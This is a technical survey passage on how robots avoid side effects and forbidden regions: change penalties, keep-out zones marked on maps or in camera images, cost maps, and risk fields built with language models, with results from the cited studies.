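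The results in the other three tasks were mixed. In one, the agent caused only 28% of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned more reward. In another, it caused 63% of them and earned less reward. In the last, it still caused three quarters of them, and a plain penalty on changed cells did much better. That penalty compares the grid with its starting state, which works when little changes by itself. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent trained with it wandered about and usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues tested their agents on the same levels used for training. The agents also saw a window of 25 by 25 grid cells, which is much easier to interpret than a camera image.

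*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* adjusts $\lambda$ during operation, instead of fixing it beforehand, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is weaker than guaranteeing that they never occur.

### A change penalty for a robot that sees

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, tested a simpler penalty on an agent with a camera. Their simulated robot sees its surroundings as depth images, drives to an object, picks it up and carries it to given coordinates. At each step they add

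$$\lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$$

to the reward, where $d_t$ is the total distance of all other objects from their starting positions. Pushing a toaster 10 cm costs the robot something, and pushing it back earns nearly all of that back. The robot may therefore move a chair out of its way and return it, which the trained agents did in about 5% of runs.

Without the penalty, the robot succeeded in 82.7% of runs in unfamiliar scenes with unfamiliar objects, but it succeeded and left everything else within about a centimetre of its starting position in only 35.5%. Training with the penalty from the beginning lowered these rates to 18.0% and 10.5%. In most of these training attempts, the robot learned to pick up the object, collect the bonus for doing so, and end the run a few steps later, before it could bump into anything.

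Ni and colleagues got better results by first training the robot without the penalty and adding it once the robot could do the task. Success was then 80.1%, and success without disturbance rose to 46.5%. They also tried a method that treats avoiding disturbance as a constraint and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. With the better of its two settings, success without disturbance was only 15.2%, and with the other the robot never succeeded at the task. Treating something as a constraint during training doesn't ensure that the resulting policy respects it.

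This is clearer evidence than the gridworld results that a change penalty can influence a robot that works from images. But about four in ten of the successful runs still left something out of place. The penalty also used exact object positions from the simulator, so a real robot would need either to be trained in simulation or to measure the positions another way. Because the penalty depends only on position, it would be zero for a vase that cracked where it stood, and the same for a newspaper or a vase pushed 30 cm.

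### Changes that the task needs

A robot that left everything as it was would be useless. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A hard constraint against irreversible change would rule out the omelette whatever the reward for it, so they prefer a penalty. With a suitable penalty weight $\beta$, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. However, somebody has to choose $\beta$, and the same value has to allow the omelette and protect the vase.

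Shah and colleagues built a case in which the penalty blocks a change the person wants. Alice wants a toy train to keep running, which requires a fresh battery, but she tells the robot only to go to a purple door. Agents with a change penalty or with relative reachability treat using up a battery as a side effect, so they leave the battery alone and the train stops. Even when the task reward includes the train, they deliver the battery only if the penalty weight is small.

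Their alternative is to infer what Alice cares about in the room from the state in which the robot finds it. Suppose she has crossed the room five times, and that someone indifferent to the vase would walk into it and break it on half of their crossings. If she were indifferent, the vase would have a 1/32 chance of surviving. If she avoids it on purpose, it almost certainly survives. Finding the vase whole is therefore strong evidence that she wants it whole, even though the robot has never watched her. An unworn carpet provides no such evidence if it would look the same whether or not she walked on it.

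In the algorithm, a list of weights $\theta$ describes how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The robot looks for the weights that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable, adding up over every history $\tau$ that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

It then adds the inferred reward to a weighted version of the task reward, so the result is again a soft cost. In the train example, the robot knew there had been two batteries, and saw that one was gone and the train was running. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because that explained the evidence almost as well.

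The inference fails when Alice never had occasion to break the vase. In one room, the vase stood far from her path but on the robot's. Alice would also have left it whole if she were indifferent to it, so the robot learned nothing about her wishes and broke it. With either of the two change penalties, the robot left it intact. When Shah and colleagues assumed that Alice might have started anywhere, the robot considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it did not break it. A freshly iced cake would be a hard case for a related reason. If it has been on the table for only ten minutes, the robot can infer little about anyone's wishes from its intact icing.

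Shah and colleagues did all of this in gridworlds. They gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked and wrote the list of features by hand. They call these assumptions unrealistic but necessary when the only evidence is a single state. A photograph of a living room doesn't provide the model or the list of features.

### Empty space

Keep-still goals do little to protect empty space. If a robot carries a cup of water over a laptop without spilling any, only the cup has moved and the robot can still reach every state it could reach before, so a change penalty is close to zero. If the robot's model predicts a 1% chance of a spill, the expected penalty is 1% of the penalty for a ruined laptop, and the benefit of a shorter route may outweigh that.

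Clicking on the air above the laptop doesn't help either, because the click lands on whatever is visible behind that spot, perhaps a wall. The better video model of Ebert and colleagues correctly predicts that the wall stays still as the cup passes in front of it, so the plan receives no extra penalty.

A robot can sometimes infer a keep-out region from the state of the room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice (2020)* describes a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably avoided walking on it, and the robot can conclude that it should too. This works because footsteps leave marks on a carpet. The air above a laptop looks the same whether or not people carry drinks through it, so a person who wants the robot to keep out of that space has to show the robot where it is.

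## Marking forbidden regions on maps, camera images and the scene itself

Owners of robot vacuums already mark forbidden regions on maps. In Narwal's app, they outline an area on a floor map or select a whole room, and the robot keeps out of it. They can't select the room with the base station, presumably because the robot has to return there to charge.

A zone can also forbid one activity and allow another. The app offers the settings "No Vacuum & Mop", "No Vacuum" and "No Mop", so a person can keep a wet mop off a rug that still needs vacuuming. If $\mathcal K$ is the outline of the rug, $p$ the robot's position and $a$ its current activity, the failure set for "No Mop" is

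$$\mathcal F=\{(p,a): p\in\mathcal K \text{ and } a=\text{mopping}\}$$

Brunke and colleagues' laptop rule has the same form, because it applies to a cup of water but not to a dry sponge.

Floor robots often plan on an occupancy grid, a map divided into small cells that each hold the probability that something solid is there. To add a keep-out zone, the software sets the cells inside it to "occupied", and the planner then routes the robot around them as it would around a wall.

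*Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) describes drawing keep-out zones on a map as inaccurate because people have trouble matching points on the map to points in the room. The corner of a room is easy to find on a map, but a carpet in the middle of an open floor may not appear on it.

### Borders drawn on the floor

Drawing on the floor itself avoids this problem. In *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (Sprute, Rasch and colleagues, 2017), a person leads the robot along the intended border by showing it visual markers. *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaces the markers with a laser pointer. The robot follows the red dot across the floor, and its recorded path becomes the border. If the path ends close to where it began, the software treats it as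 a closed loop, such as one around a carpet. Otherwise, the software extends both ends in straight lines, so a short line across a doorway closes off the room behind it.

A line doesn't determine which side of it is forbidden. The person therefore also points the laser at a spot on the forbidden side, the seed point $s$. The software finds the set $A(s)$ of all map cells that it can reach from $s$ without crossing the border or a wall, and changes the map $M$ to

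$$M'(c)=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } c\in A(s)\\ M(c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a cell and $\delta$ is the new occupancy probability. With $\delta=1$ the region is as impassable as a wall. Sprute and colleagues suggest that a later version could use 0.75 to mean that the robot should avoid the region unless it has to enter, which would make the prohibition a soft cost.

In the 2017 laser test, 15 people with little knowledge of robots each outlined a carpet of 2.00 by 1.25 metres. Sprute and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the area shared by the drawn and correct regions by the total area the two covered. Participants averaged 66.4% and took an average of 112 seconds to draw the border. With the visual markers, the same people averaged 65.2% in 129 seconds. A practised user averaged 84.6% with the laser, but on ten other borders of different lengths.

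Overlap is a poor measure of how well a border protects something, because a border that is too small can score the same as one that is too large. The carpet covers 2.5 m². A border that encloses only 1.66 m² of it scores 66.4%, and so does one that encloses the whole carpet plus 1.27 m² of bare floor. The smaller region leaves a third of the carpet open to the robot, whereas the larger one protects all of it and only keeps the robot off some bare floor. Sprute and colleagues checked that the robot respects a border with one example, in which its route crossed the carpet before the border was added and went around it afterwards. They did not count how often the robot entered a forbidden region over many runs.

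The 2019 study added three cameras on the ceiling, so that the person no longer had to wait for the robot to follow the dot. Fifteen people tried both versions on three tasks. The figures are median overlaps:

| Task | Robot's own camera | With ceiling cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Close off a room | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| Keep the robot off a carpet | 0.779 | 0.856 |
| Confine the robot to a dirty corner | 0.906 | 0.878 |

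People finished between 2.2 and 2.8 times as fast with the ceiling cameras, but they failed in 4 of 45 runs with each version. In all eight failures, they put the seed point on the wrong side of the line. This reverses the instruction, so a robot meant to clean only the dirty corner stays out of it and cleans the rest of the room. Some people were unsure where to put the seed point, especially when confining the robot to the corner, because the forbidden region was then everything outside it. Others weren't concentrating and noticed the mistake only afterwards. The version with ceiling cameras also displayed the finished map on a screen, but people made the mistake just as often with it.

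A tablet can instead show the result in the room. In the system tested in *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017), a person points a tablet with a depth camera at the floor and selects the border points and the seed point. The tablet then draws the blocked cells over the live camera picture, so the person can correct a mistake at once. In a test with 15 non-experts, this method was about as accurate as the laser or the markers and took significantly less time.

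*Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021) examines whether the way people mark a region affects how much they trust the robot. Thirty people at a college marked zones by clicking on a map, putting plastic cones on the floor, or placing virtual cones through a phone. Zones protecting a rickety table with a fragile object on it averaged about 1.9 m² on the map and 1.2 m² with either kind of cone. The paper treats a smaller zone as a sign of greater trust. Difficulty reading the map is a less likely explanation, because in a pilot the three methods gave zones of roughly equal size when people marked the same region. However, only ten people used each method for the table task.

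Most participants (60%) preferred the phone, and 73% preferred having the robot confirm the zone by driving around it. The study recorded where people put fragile things and how much they trusted the robot, but not whether the robot entered a zone.

### Boxes in a planning scene

A border on the floor is enough for a robot that can't leave the ground, but a region for an arm also needs a height. PickNik's *Keepout Zones and Saving/Loading Planning Scene* explains how to add such a region in MoveIt Pro, the company's software for robot arms. An operator adds a box to the planning scene, the software's 3D model of the robot's surroundings, and sets the box's size, position and rotation by typing numbers or dragging. The planner then treats the inside of the box as an obstacle even if nothing is there, so a box works well for keeping the arm out of the air above a laptop.

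Every box has a name, and the error message includes that name when the box causes planning to fail. If the arm can't find a route to deliver the mug, the operator can see which box is in the way and decide whether to shrink it. The operator can also add allowed collisions, which let particular things enter a box. Scene files don't store these exceptions, and loading a file removes them for the objects it replaces. The arm then has less freedom than the operator intended, which is safer than having more.

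The operator still has to judge on a screen whether the box covers the right space. PickNik recommends making the box more transparent and comparing it with the point cloud, the surface points measured by the robot's sensors. Augmented reality can put this comparison in the workspace. *ARC-LfD*, by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, displays a skill learned from demonstrations in the place where the robot will perform it, and lets users adapt the skill by editing its constraints. An earlier interface of theirs displays the demonstrated and learned paths together with their constraints. A person can then see both the forbidden region and the path that is supposed to avoid it before the arm moves.

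### From a stroke to a volume

Drawing on a camera image takes less effort than positioning a box. Suppose a person draws a loop around the laptop in the robot's camera image. A depth camera records, for every pixel, how far away the visible surface is. If a pixel on the loop has the image coordinates $(x,y)$ and the depth $Z$, the corresponding point lies a distance $Z$ in front of the camera, and its offsets from the line straight ahead, $X$ sideways and $Y$ vertically, are

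$$(X,\,Y)=Z\cdot\left(\frac{x-c_x}{f_x},\ \frac{y-c_y}{f_y}\right)$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels, and $(c_x,c_y)$ is the point where its optical axis meets the image, usually near the centre. Sprute and colleagues use this formula to let the robot follow the laser dot. The formula gives the point's position relative to the camera, which the software converts to the robot's coordinates using the camera's position and orientation.

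The same formula shows how much a careless stroke matters. If the line is $\Delta x$ pixels off, the point in space is off by

$$\frac{\Delta x}{f_x}Z=\frac{20}{600}\times 1.2\text{ m}=0.04\text{ m}$$

for an error of 20 pixels, a focal length of 600 pixels and a surface 1.2 metres away. This 4 cm applies to a surface that faces the camera. If the camera views a table at an angle of 30 degrees to its surface, the same 20 pixels in the direction away from the camera come to about 8 cm. An error of one degree in the camera's recorded orientation would add another 2 cm.

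Software that reads the drawing can add its own errors. *Robotic Visual Instruction Supplementary Material* (Li, Gong and colleagues) describes a test of the program that finds the ends and bends of arrows. The test counts a point as correct if it lies within 50 pixels of the true one, which would be 10 cm in the example above.

Errors in depth can be much larger. If the person tracing the vase goes a few pixels past its edge, the camera returns the depth of the wall behind, and that part of the outline ends up on the wall. Glass makes this worse because depth cameras often measure the surface behind it.

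Without a depth value, a pixel fixes only a ray, the straight line from the camera through every point that would appear at that pixel. Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *L2D2* that a path drawn on an image has infinitely many possible counterparts in three dimensions. Adding a depth value for each pixel picks out one point on each ray, so the loop around the laptop becomes a ring of points on the table, which still isn't a volume.

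One way to get a volume from the loop is to forbid everything that would appear inside it. This produces a cone with its tip at the camera, which is the wrong shape. Suppose the camera hangs 1.2 metres above a laptop 36 cm wide. With the same focal length, the laptop spans 180 pixels. At 60 cm above the table, 180 pixels cover only 18 cm, so the arm could carry a small cup over the laptop, 14 cm from its centre, without entering the cone. If the camera is to the side, the cone also includes all the space between the camera and the laptop.

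A vertical column fits the prohibition better. The software fills in the ring to get an area $A$ on the table and extends it upward to a height $h$:

$$\mathcal K=\{(x,y,z): (x,y)\in A,\ 0\le z\le h\}$$

In this formula, $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positions in the room, with $z$ measured from the tabletop. The right $h$ depends on the reason for the prohibition. To keep the gripper from touching a cake, a few centimetres above the icing are enough. A column above the laptop has to reach as high as the arm can lift a cup, because spilled water falls from any height. The loop looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine $h$. The person could type in the height, as in MoveIt Pro, or draw on a second image taken from another angle, since two rays that meet fix a point in space. Mehta and colleagues describe an earlier system that reconstructs a 3D path from drawings on two views. If the software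 has to guess, a column as tall as the arm's reach is the cautious choice, but it prevents the arm from reaching over the cake.

### Allowing for the robot's size

A planner for a floor robot often represents the robot by its centre alone. If it only keeps the centre out of the region, half the robot can still hang over the edge. The software therefore enlarges the region by the robot's radius $r$ and by a margin $m$ for errors:

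$$\mathcal K^+=\{p: \operatorname{dist}(p,\mathcal K)\le r+m\}$$

A robot with a radius of 17 cm, given a 4 cm margin for careless drawing, must keep its centre more than 21 cm from the forbidden region. This matters when a robot traces a border by driving along it, because the recorded line is the path of the robot's centre. If the robot later drove its centre up to that line, 17 cm of its body would be on the carpet.

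A single radius can't describe an arm adequately, so the software has to compare the shape of each part of the arm, and of whatever it is carrying, with the region at every point along the planned path. If the prohibition concerns only the water, the software needs to check the cup but not the elbow. It still has to add the margin $m$, because an exact model of the arm doesn't correct a badly placed region.

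A wide margin around a forbidden region can make the task impossible. A round robot 34 cm across fits through a 40 cm gap between the region and a wall, but an 8 cm margin around the region narrows the gap to 32 cm. If that gap is the only way to the kitchen, the robot can't clean the kitchen, and the person who drew the region may not know that the margin is the cause.

### When the marked object moves

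A region drawn around a bathroom can stay where it is for years, but one drawn around a vase is out of date as soon as somebody moves the vase. If the vase ends up 30 cm away, the robot avoids an empty patch of table and may drive the mug into the vase.

Updating a region may not change the path of a robot that is already moving. PickNik states that a zone loaded from a file applies only to motions planned afterwards, and that MoveIt Pro doesn't re-check a trajectory in progress. Regions can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. The laser system in *This Far, No Further* had no way to remove a border, and Sprute and colleagues list removal as future work.

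The software could attach the region to the vase so that the region moves with it. It would then have to track the vase continuously, even when the arm blocks the camera's view of it. The older video model of Ebert and colleagues lost the obstacle in this same situation. If the tracker loses the vase, stopping the arm is safer than relying on the last known position, although the arm may stop often.

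Another option is to put the mark on the object itself. *Evaluation of Physical Marker Interfaces for Protecting Visual Privacy from Mobile Robots* (2016) compares three ways to tell a robot janitor which objects in an office are private. People put markers on the objects, pointed at them with a wand, or clicked them on a computer screen, and the robot blurred the chosen objects in its video. A marker stays on a mug when someone moves it to another desk. The study evaluated the efficiency and usability of the three methods for privacy, not whether a robot avoided touching anything. For a keep-out region, the robot would have to find the marker and know how far the region extends around it.

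### Sketch languages and the missing "forbidden" sign

People who draw instructions on a camera image usually draw more than one kind of mark, but most current sketch languages have no mark for forbidden objects. If they did, a user could mark a vase as forbidden in the same drawing they use to instruct the robot to move a mug across the table.

Li and colleagues number their arrows and circles to tell two robot arms apart, but they have no mark for a place to avoid. If they added one, such as a red hatched area over the vase, their program would erase it, because it finds the arrows in a cluttered image by turning every pixel white except those in the colour of the current step. The vision-language model that interprets the drawing would still receive the mark, but Li and colleagues report that in early tests this model confused left with right and mistook curved paths for rotations.

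Their tests measured whether the robot completed the task and how well its motion matched the drawing. Twenty people watched videos and rated the match from 0 to 5. A robot that reached a mostly accurate end state by an imprecise path received a 4. If a person drew an arrow around the vase, a robot that cut the corner and brushed against the vase could therefore still score a 4.

In L2D2, people draw the robot's path on an image and mark where the gripper should rotate, open or close. They also point out objects whose positions may change, and the software moves those objects in artificial images so people can redraw the task for each new arrangement. A few physical corrections supply some of what the drawings leave out. In the user study, people made about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations. Mehta and colleagues report better task performance than with other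 sketching methods, and less time and effort than with physical demonstrations. L2D2's drawing language has no mark for a keep-out region, so people can only draw paths that go around it.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a prohibition icon among its seven symbols for correcting a robot that is about to fail or has failed. The others are straight arrows, curved arrows for rotation, a crosshair for a target, a pair of crosshairs for two things that should line up, labels for opening and closing the gripper, and a rewind icon. The prohibition icon sits on the gripper and means that the gripper should halt, but it doesn't identify a place or an object to avoid. A halt could prevent a collision with a vase, for example, if it came in time, but the symbol would not stop the arm from heading for the vase again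 on its next attempt.

Zeng and colleagues trained a vision-language model to watch the robot and draw these symbols when something goes wrong. They tested it with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps camera images and a text instruction directly to robot actions. The tasks were putting a stapler in a drawer, sorting two objects into bowls, and opening a drawer to put a cube inside. Two versions of the policy succeeded in 52.4% and 50.8% of 63 trials each without corrections, and in 73.0% and 74.6% with them. These figures measure recovery from failed attempts, and a run could still count as a success if the arm knocked something over on the way.

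The original VLA could not follow the symbols. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained one version on extra examples of motions with symbols drawn over them, and for the other they used a separate controller that moves the gripper to the points the symbols mark. To support a "forbidden" sign, engineers would similarly have to train the policy on examples in which the robot keeps out of marked regions, or pass the region to a planner that can check the path against it.

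## Cost maps with avoidance terms

Marking a region as occupied closes it to the robot. A value map is a grid over space whose cells hold numbers that attract or repel the robot to different degrees, so a vase can repel it strongly and a cushion only a little. The avoidance map is the part that marks what to stay away from. The planner adds up these numbers along a path, so a prohibition in a value map is usually a soft cost.

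### Repulsive potentials

The idea goes back to robot controllers that used forces instead of grids. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, describes an arm that moves through an artificial field in which the destination attracts the gripper and obstacles repel it. The repulsion comes from a potential, a quantity that rises near an obstacle and pushes the arm toward lower values, much as a slope pushes a ball downhill. If $\rho$ is the shortest distance to the obstacle, the potential is

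$$U(\rho)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\eta\left(\dfrac1\rho-\dfrac1{\rho_0}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho\le\rho_0\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \rho>\rho_0\end{cases}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the repulsion, and $\rho_0$ is the distance beyond which the vase has no effect on the arm. If $\rho_0$ is 20 cm, the potential 5 cm from the vase is 9 times its value at 10 cm, and the potential 1 cm away is 361 times its value at 10 cm. The potential becomes infinite at the surface of the vase.

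In theory, the arm can therefore never touch the vase. But real motors have limited strength, so a fast arm may reach the vase before the repulsion can stop it. For this reason, Khatib makes $\rho_0$ depend on the arm's speed and on how quickly it can slow down. The controller updated its commands 225 times a second, and with a vision system it steered a real arm around moving obstacles.

The field can also stop the arm before it reaches its destination. If the vase stands exactly between the mug and its destination, the attraction pulls the arm straight toward the vase and the repulsion pushes it straight back. The arm stops where the two forces cancel, even though a path around the vase exists. This point is a local minimum because the combined potential is higher everywhere nearby. Khatib expects local minima in cluttered surroundings and suggests that a higher-level planner supply intermediate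 goals.

*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* instead builds the potential field from harmonic functions. The value of a harmonic function at any point is the average of the values around it, so no free point can be lower than all its neighbours. This removes local minima even in cluttered environments, but the environment must be known.

Khatib's method represented obstacles as combinations of simple shapes such as boxes, cylinders and cones. Somebody had to supply those shapes, and the method cannot identify which of them is the vase from the instruction "watch out for the vase".

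### From a sentence to a grid of costs

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated that step with a language model, GPT-4. Given a typed instruction such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", GPT-4 writes short Python programs. One divides the instruction into stages, such as grasping the handle and pulling it. Another chooses the maps that each stage needs, and others fill them in.

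The code finds the vase with a detector that draws a box around an object named in words. A second model traces the object's outline inside the box, and a tracker follows that outline through the video. The code uses depth images to convert the outline into 3D points.

The avoidance map is a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, all initially 0. The code writes a high number into the cells around the vase. A Gaussian filter then replaces each number with a weighted average of the numbers near it, which makes paths smoother but also blurs the border of the region. At the flat edge of a large forbidden block, the filtered value is only about half the value deep inside, and some of the cost spreads to cells that the code left free.

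A second grid, the affordance map, attracts the gripper to the handle, with values that fall as the distance from it grows. The system normalises both grids, meaning that it rescales their numbers to a common range, and gives attraction twice the weight of avoidance. If $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the rescaled affordance and avoidance maps, the cost of a cell $p$ is

$$C(p)=-2\hat A(p)+\hat B(p)$$

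A greedy search looks for a path through low-cost cells by repeatedly choosing the most promising next step. The robot carries out the first step, and the system replans from the latest camera images five times a second. Replanning is this fast because the system reuses the language model's code until the stage ends.

The prohibition is given in words, but only the first step uses them, so a mask drawn on the camera image could fill the same cells.

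If normalisation rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, only the relative sizes of the values matter. The language model cannot protect a lone vase better by writing 100 into its cells instead of 1, because the highest value becomes 1 either way. When a vase rated 1 shares the table with a hot pan rated 10, the vase's cells drop to 0.1, so adding the pan weakens the vase's protection.

The 2:1 weighting in favour of the task still allows strong avoidance at close range. Under the same assumption, full avoidance raises a cell's cost as much as placing it farther from the handle by half the largest distance on the map. Neighbouring cells differ far less than that in their distance from the handle, so a search that moves cell by cell will usually turn away from the vase. The search can also get stuck in front of the vase, for the same reason as Khatib's arm. Huang and colleagues note the resemblance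 to potential fields.

In a test with everyday objects such as a mug, a banana and headphones, a real robot arm had to move to the top of one object while staying away from another. The arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and in 8 of 10 when people pushed it or shifted the objects during the run. A comparison system, whose language model could only call ready-made movements such as "move to this position", failed all 20 trials.

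Pushing an object was harder. The table gives success rates in simulation, each from 20 trials. "Familiar" means that the colours, positions and distances in the instruction could appear in the examples given to the language model.

| Task | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| Move while keeping a set distance from a block | 85% | 90% |
| Push a block to a position | 80% | 75% |
| Push a block to a position, away from an obstacle | 45% | 55% |

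For pushing, the map applies to the block, not the gripper, so the system must predict where the block will go. Its model shifts the block's points in the direction of the push. A block that turns as it slides may miss the predicted position, and adding an obstacle leaves less room for that error. The drops are 35 and 20 percentage points, although their sizes are uncertain with 20 trials per figure.

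Huang and colleagues divided the failures by cause in simulation, where the true positions of all objects were available for comparison. Their system made fewer mistakes in specifying costs than two alternatives. On the real robot, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how an object initially lay and less reliable for parts of objects, so the language model's map was usually sensible but sometimes placed incorrectly.

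### How large a penalty has to be

Even a correctly placed map may not keep the robot out. Consider a planner that pays 1 for every step and an additional penalty $w$ for every forbidden cell on its path. The straight path takes 10 steps and crosses 3 forbidden cells, so it costs $10+3w$. A detour takes 16 steps and crosses none. The planner takes the detour only if

$$10+3w>16,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>2$$

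If someone puts a large box on the table so that the detour takes 30 steps, the penalty must exceed $20/3$, or about 6.67. A designer who tested the robot with $w=5$ before the box arrived would have seen it go around the vase every time, but with the box there it goes straight through the vase, even though the map and the instruction are the same.

Small violations are the hardest to deter. If the straight path crosses only one forbidden cell, at a corner, the robot takes the 16-step detour only when $w$ exceeds 6, three times the original threshold. A robot with a moderate penalty will therefore tend to cut across the region's corners even when it avoids the middle.

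On a finite grid, a large enough penalty keeps the planner out of the forbidden region whenever a clear path exists, provided that its search finds the lowest-cost path, which a greedy search may not. A path that never visits a cell twice can't have more steps than the grid has cells, so on a grid of a million cells, a penalty greater than the cost of a million steps outweighs any detour. If no clear path exists, the planner still produces a path through the forbidden cells, which a hard constraint would prevent.

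*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) uses very large finite penalties of this kind. Its planner treats collisions as a hard constraint and adds a soft cost for positions that are risky because of what the robot is carrying. For each pair of objects, such as a cup of water and a laptop, a language model rates the risk in each of six directions on a scale from 0 to just under 1, and estimates how far the risk extends. It rates the risk high when the water is above the laptop and can rate it lower when the water is beside the laptop.

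The method converts each rating $u$ into a cost with

$$\phi(u)=50u+(10^6-50)\,u^{200}$$

The second term is negligible until $u$ comes close to 1. A rating of 0.9 gives a cost of about 45, while a rating of 0.99 gives about 134,000. Lee and colleagues call ratings from 0.99 upward "near-no-go" and say that they strongly discourage entry but don't rule it out. If a language model's ratings for a region vary between 0.9 and 0.99, the constraint in effect switches between a preference and a near-ban.

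Lee and colleagues normalise the cost field for each scene and multiply it by 1,000 before the planner uses it. If normalising means dividing by the highest value, an object that is nearly no-go reduces the cost of a high-risk object in the same scene almost to zero, as with the vase and the hot pan.

In three simulated kitchen scenes, this planner was compared with one that only avoids collisions. People had defined a reference risk map for each scene, with values from 0 to just under 1. The planners did not receive these maps.

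| Scene | Highest risk on path, collisions only | Highest risk, with risk field | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass carried through fragile objects | 0.850 | 0.153 | 0.96 → 1.86 m |
| Water carried near a laptop | 0.999 | 0.691 | 0.68 → 0.91 m |
| Banana carried near a hot stove | 0.361 | 0.083 | 1.45 → 1.75 m |

In the first scene the robot took a path almost twice as long. In the laptop case, which is the closest to a keep-out region, the path still reached a risk of 0.691. Lee and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the reference map, which extends so far around the laptop that even a detour passes through some of it. Because the simulator supplied the objects' identities and positions, the results don't include the perception errors that affected VoxPoser.

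The field also accounts for shielding by lowering the risk wherever an obstacle makes the shortest open path to the laptop longer than the straight line. For example, if a shelf covers the laptop, water spilled above the shelf won't reach it directly. In one test, a small table placed over the laptop cut the cost at a point above it from about 308,000 to 0.9. This spares the robot an unnecessary detour, but the formula is so steep that the cost also drops sharply for small obstructions that water could easily run around. For a rating of 0.99999, an obstruction that lengthens the open path by only about 5% reduces the cost from nearly a million to about 82, before any allowance for distance.

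### Grading objects by the contact they tolerate

The space above a laptop needs to stay clear, but in a crowded cupboard the more common problem is touching things. A robot that isn't allowed to touch anything often can't reach a jar at the back. A person would push a soft toy aside but keep away from a wine glass.

Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, built a planner that makes this distinction. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives a camera image with numbered objects and rates each one from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for objects that tolerate less contact. Nobody has to name the fragile objects. In one scene, it rated a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8. The software writes the ratings into a 3D grid, then flattens it into an overhead map by keeping the highest rating in each column.

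Pushing a toy bear is harmless unless it knocks over the glass behind it. For every point on the edge of an object rated 5 or lower, the software therefore samples pushes of slightly different lengths and angles, and checks where the object would end up. A push that touches nothing else scores 1. Bumping another low-rated object scores 0.6, bumping a high-rated one 0.1, and bumping the target 0.025. The average of these scores, weighted by how likely each push is, gives a safety score $f$. If $M$ is the object's rating, its adjusted cost at that point is

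$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)(10-10f)$$

and a push there costs $8+10M'$, compared with 1 for each unit of distance moved without contact. Take the bear, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. From a side where every sampled push is safe, $f$ is 1 and the push costs 23. From a side where half the weight falls on pushes that send it into the glass, $f$ is 0.55 and the push costs 45.5. The planner can therefore push the same bear from the left and walk the gripper around it on the right.

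These costs behave like the penalties in the 10-step example. In one published scene, the planner rotated the gripper and pushed a stack of books at a total cost of 23.5, because going around them would have cost 50. For fragile objects, however, Ling and colleagues use a hard constraint. The planner rejects any gripper position that overlaps an object GPT-4o rated 6 or higher. If the rating is 5, the planner can still accept contact with the object in exchange for a shorter path.

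They tested the method in 20 simulated scenes and 10 real ones. Simulated success rates were as follows:

| Planner | Reached target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids all contact | 23.33% | 15.75% |
| Uses ratings, ignores push direction | 58.25% | 57.50% |
| Full method | 78.00% | 73.75% |

When every object was rated 0, so that all contact was acceptable, the planner still succeeded in 65% of trials. Most of the improvement over avoiding all contact therefore came from simply allowing contact, and the ratings added about 9 percentage points. On the real arm, the full method succeeded in 61% of trials. An earlier system, in which a person states in words which objects the robot may hit, succeeded in 49% of trials with objects from its training images and 40% with new ones.

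Success is defined leniently here. It requires that the ratings of all objects the robot hit add up to less than 10, that contact last less than 100 seconds, and that no object a human annotator marked as unsafe move 10 cm or more. A robot that hits only the wine glass, rated 8, and slides it 9 cm passes all three tests, though that may be too far for a glass near the edge of a shelf. Unsafe objects moved an average of 2.51 cm with the full method and 1.93 cm with the planner that avoids all contact, but that planner seldom reached the target.

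The planner that avoids all contact still moved some objects. Ling and colleagues explain that the arm sometimes had no smooth sequence of joint positions for following the planned path, and came too close to the obstacles. Their own method failed on the real robot when part of the arm caught on an object, the gripper hit something while turning, or GPT-4o's ratings differed from what people wanted. The robot also follows its finished plan without looking again, so it can't react if the bear rolls further than expected.

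### Objects missing from the map

In all these systems, protection depends on software recognising the object. Every cell in an avoidance map starts at zero, and if the detector misses the vase, the cells around it stay at zero. The planner then receives the same map as if there were no vase. A larger penalty makes no difference, because it never applies to those cells.

One remedy is to reverse the default, so that contact is forbidden unless specifically allowed. *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car-like robot that may push through curtains and empty boxes. A laser scanner measures points around the robot, and a vision-language model identifies the objects it may touch. The robot must keep a minimum distance from all other points, as a hard constraint. A vase that the model overlooks therefore stays forbidden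 as long as the laser detects it.

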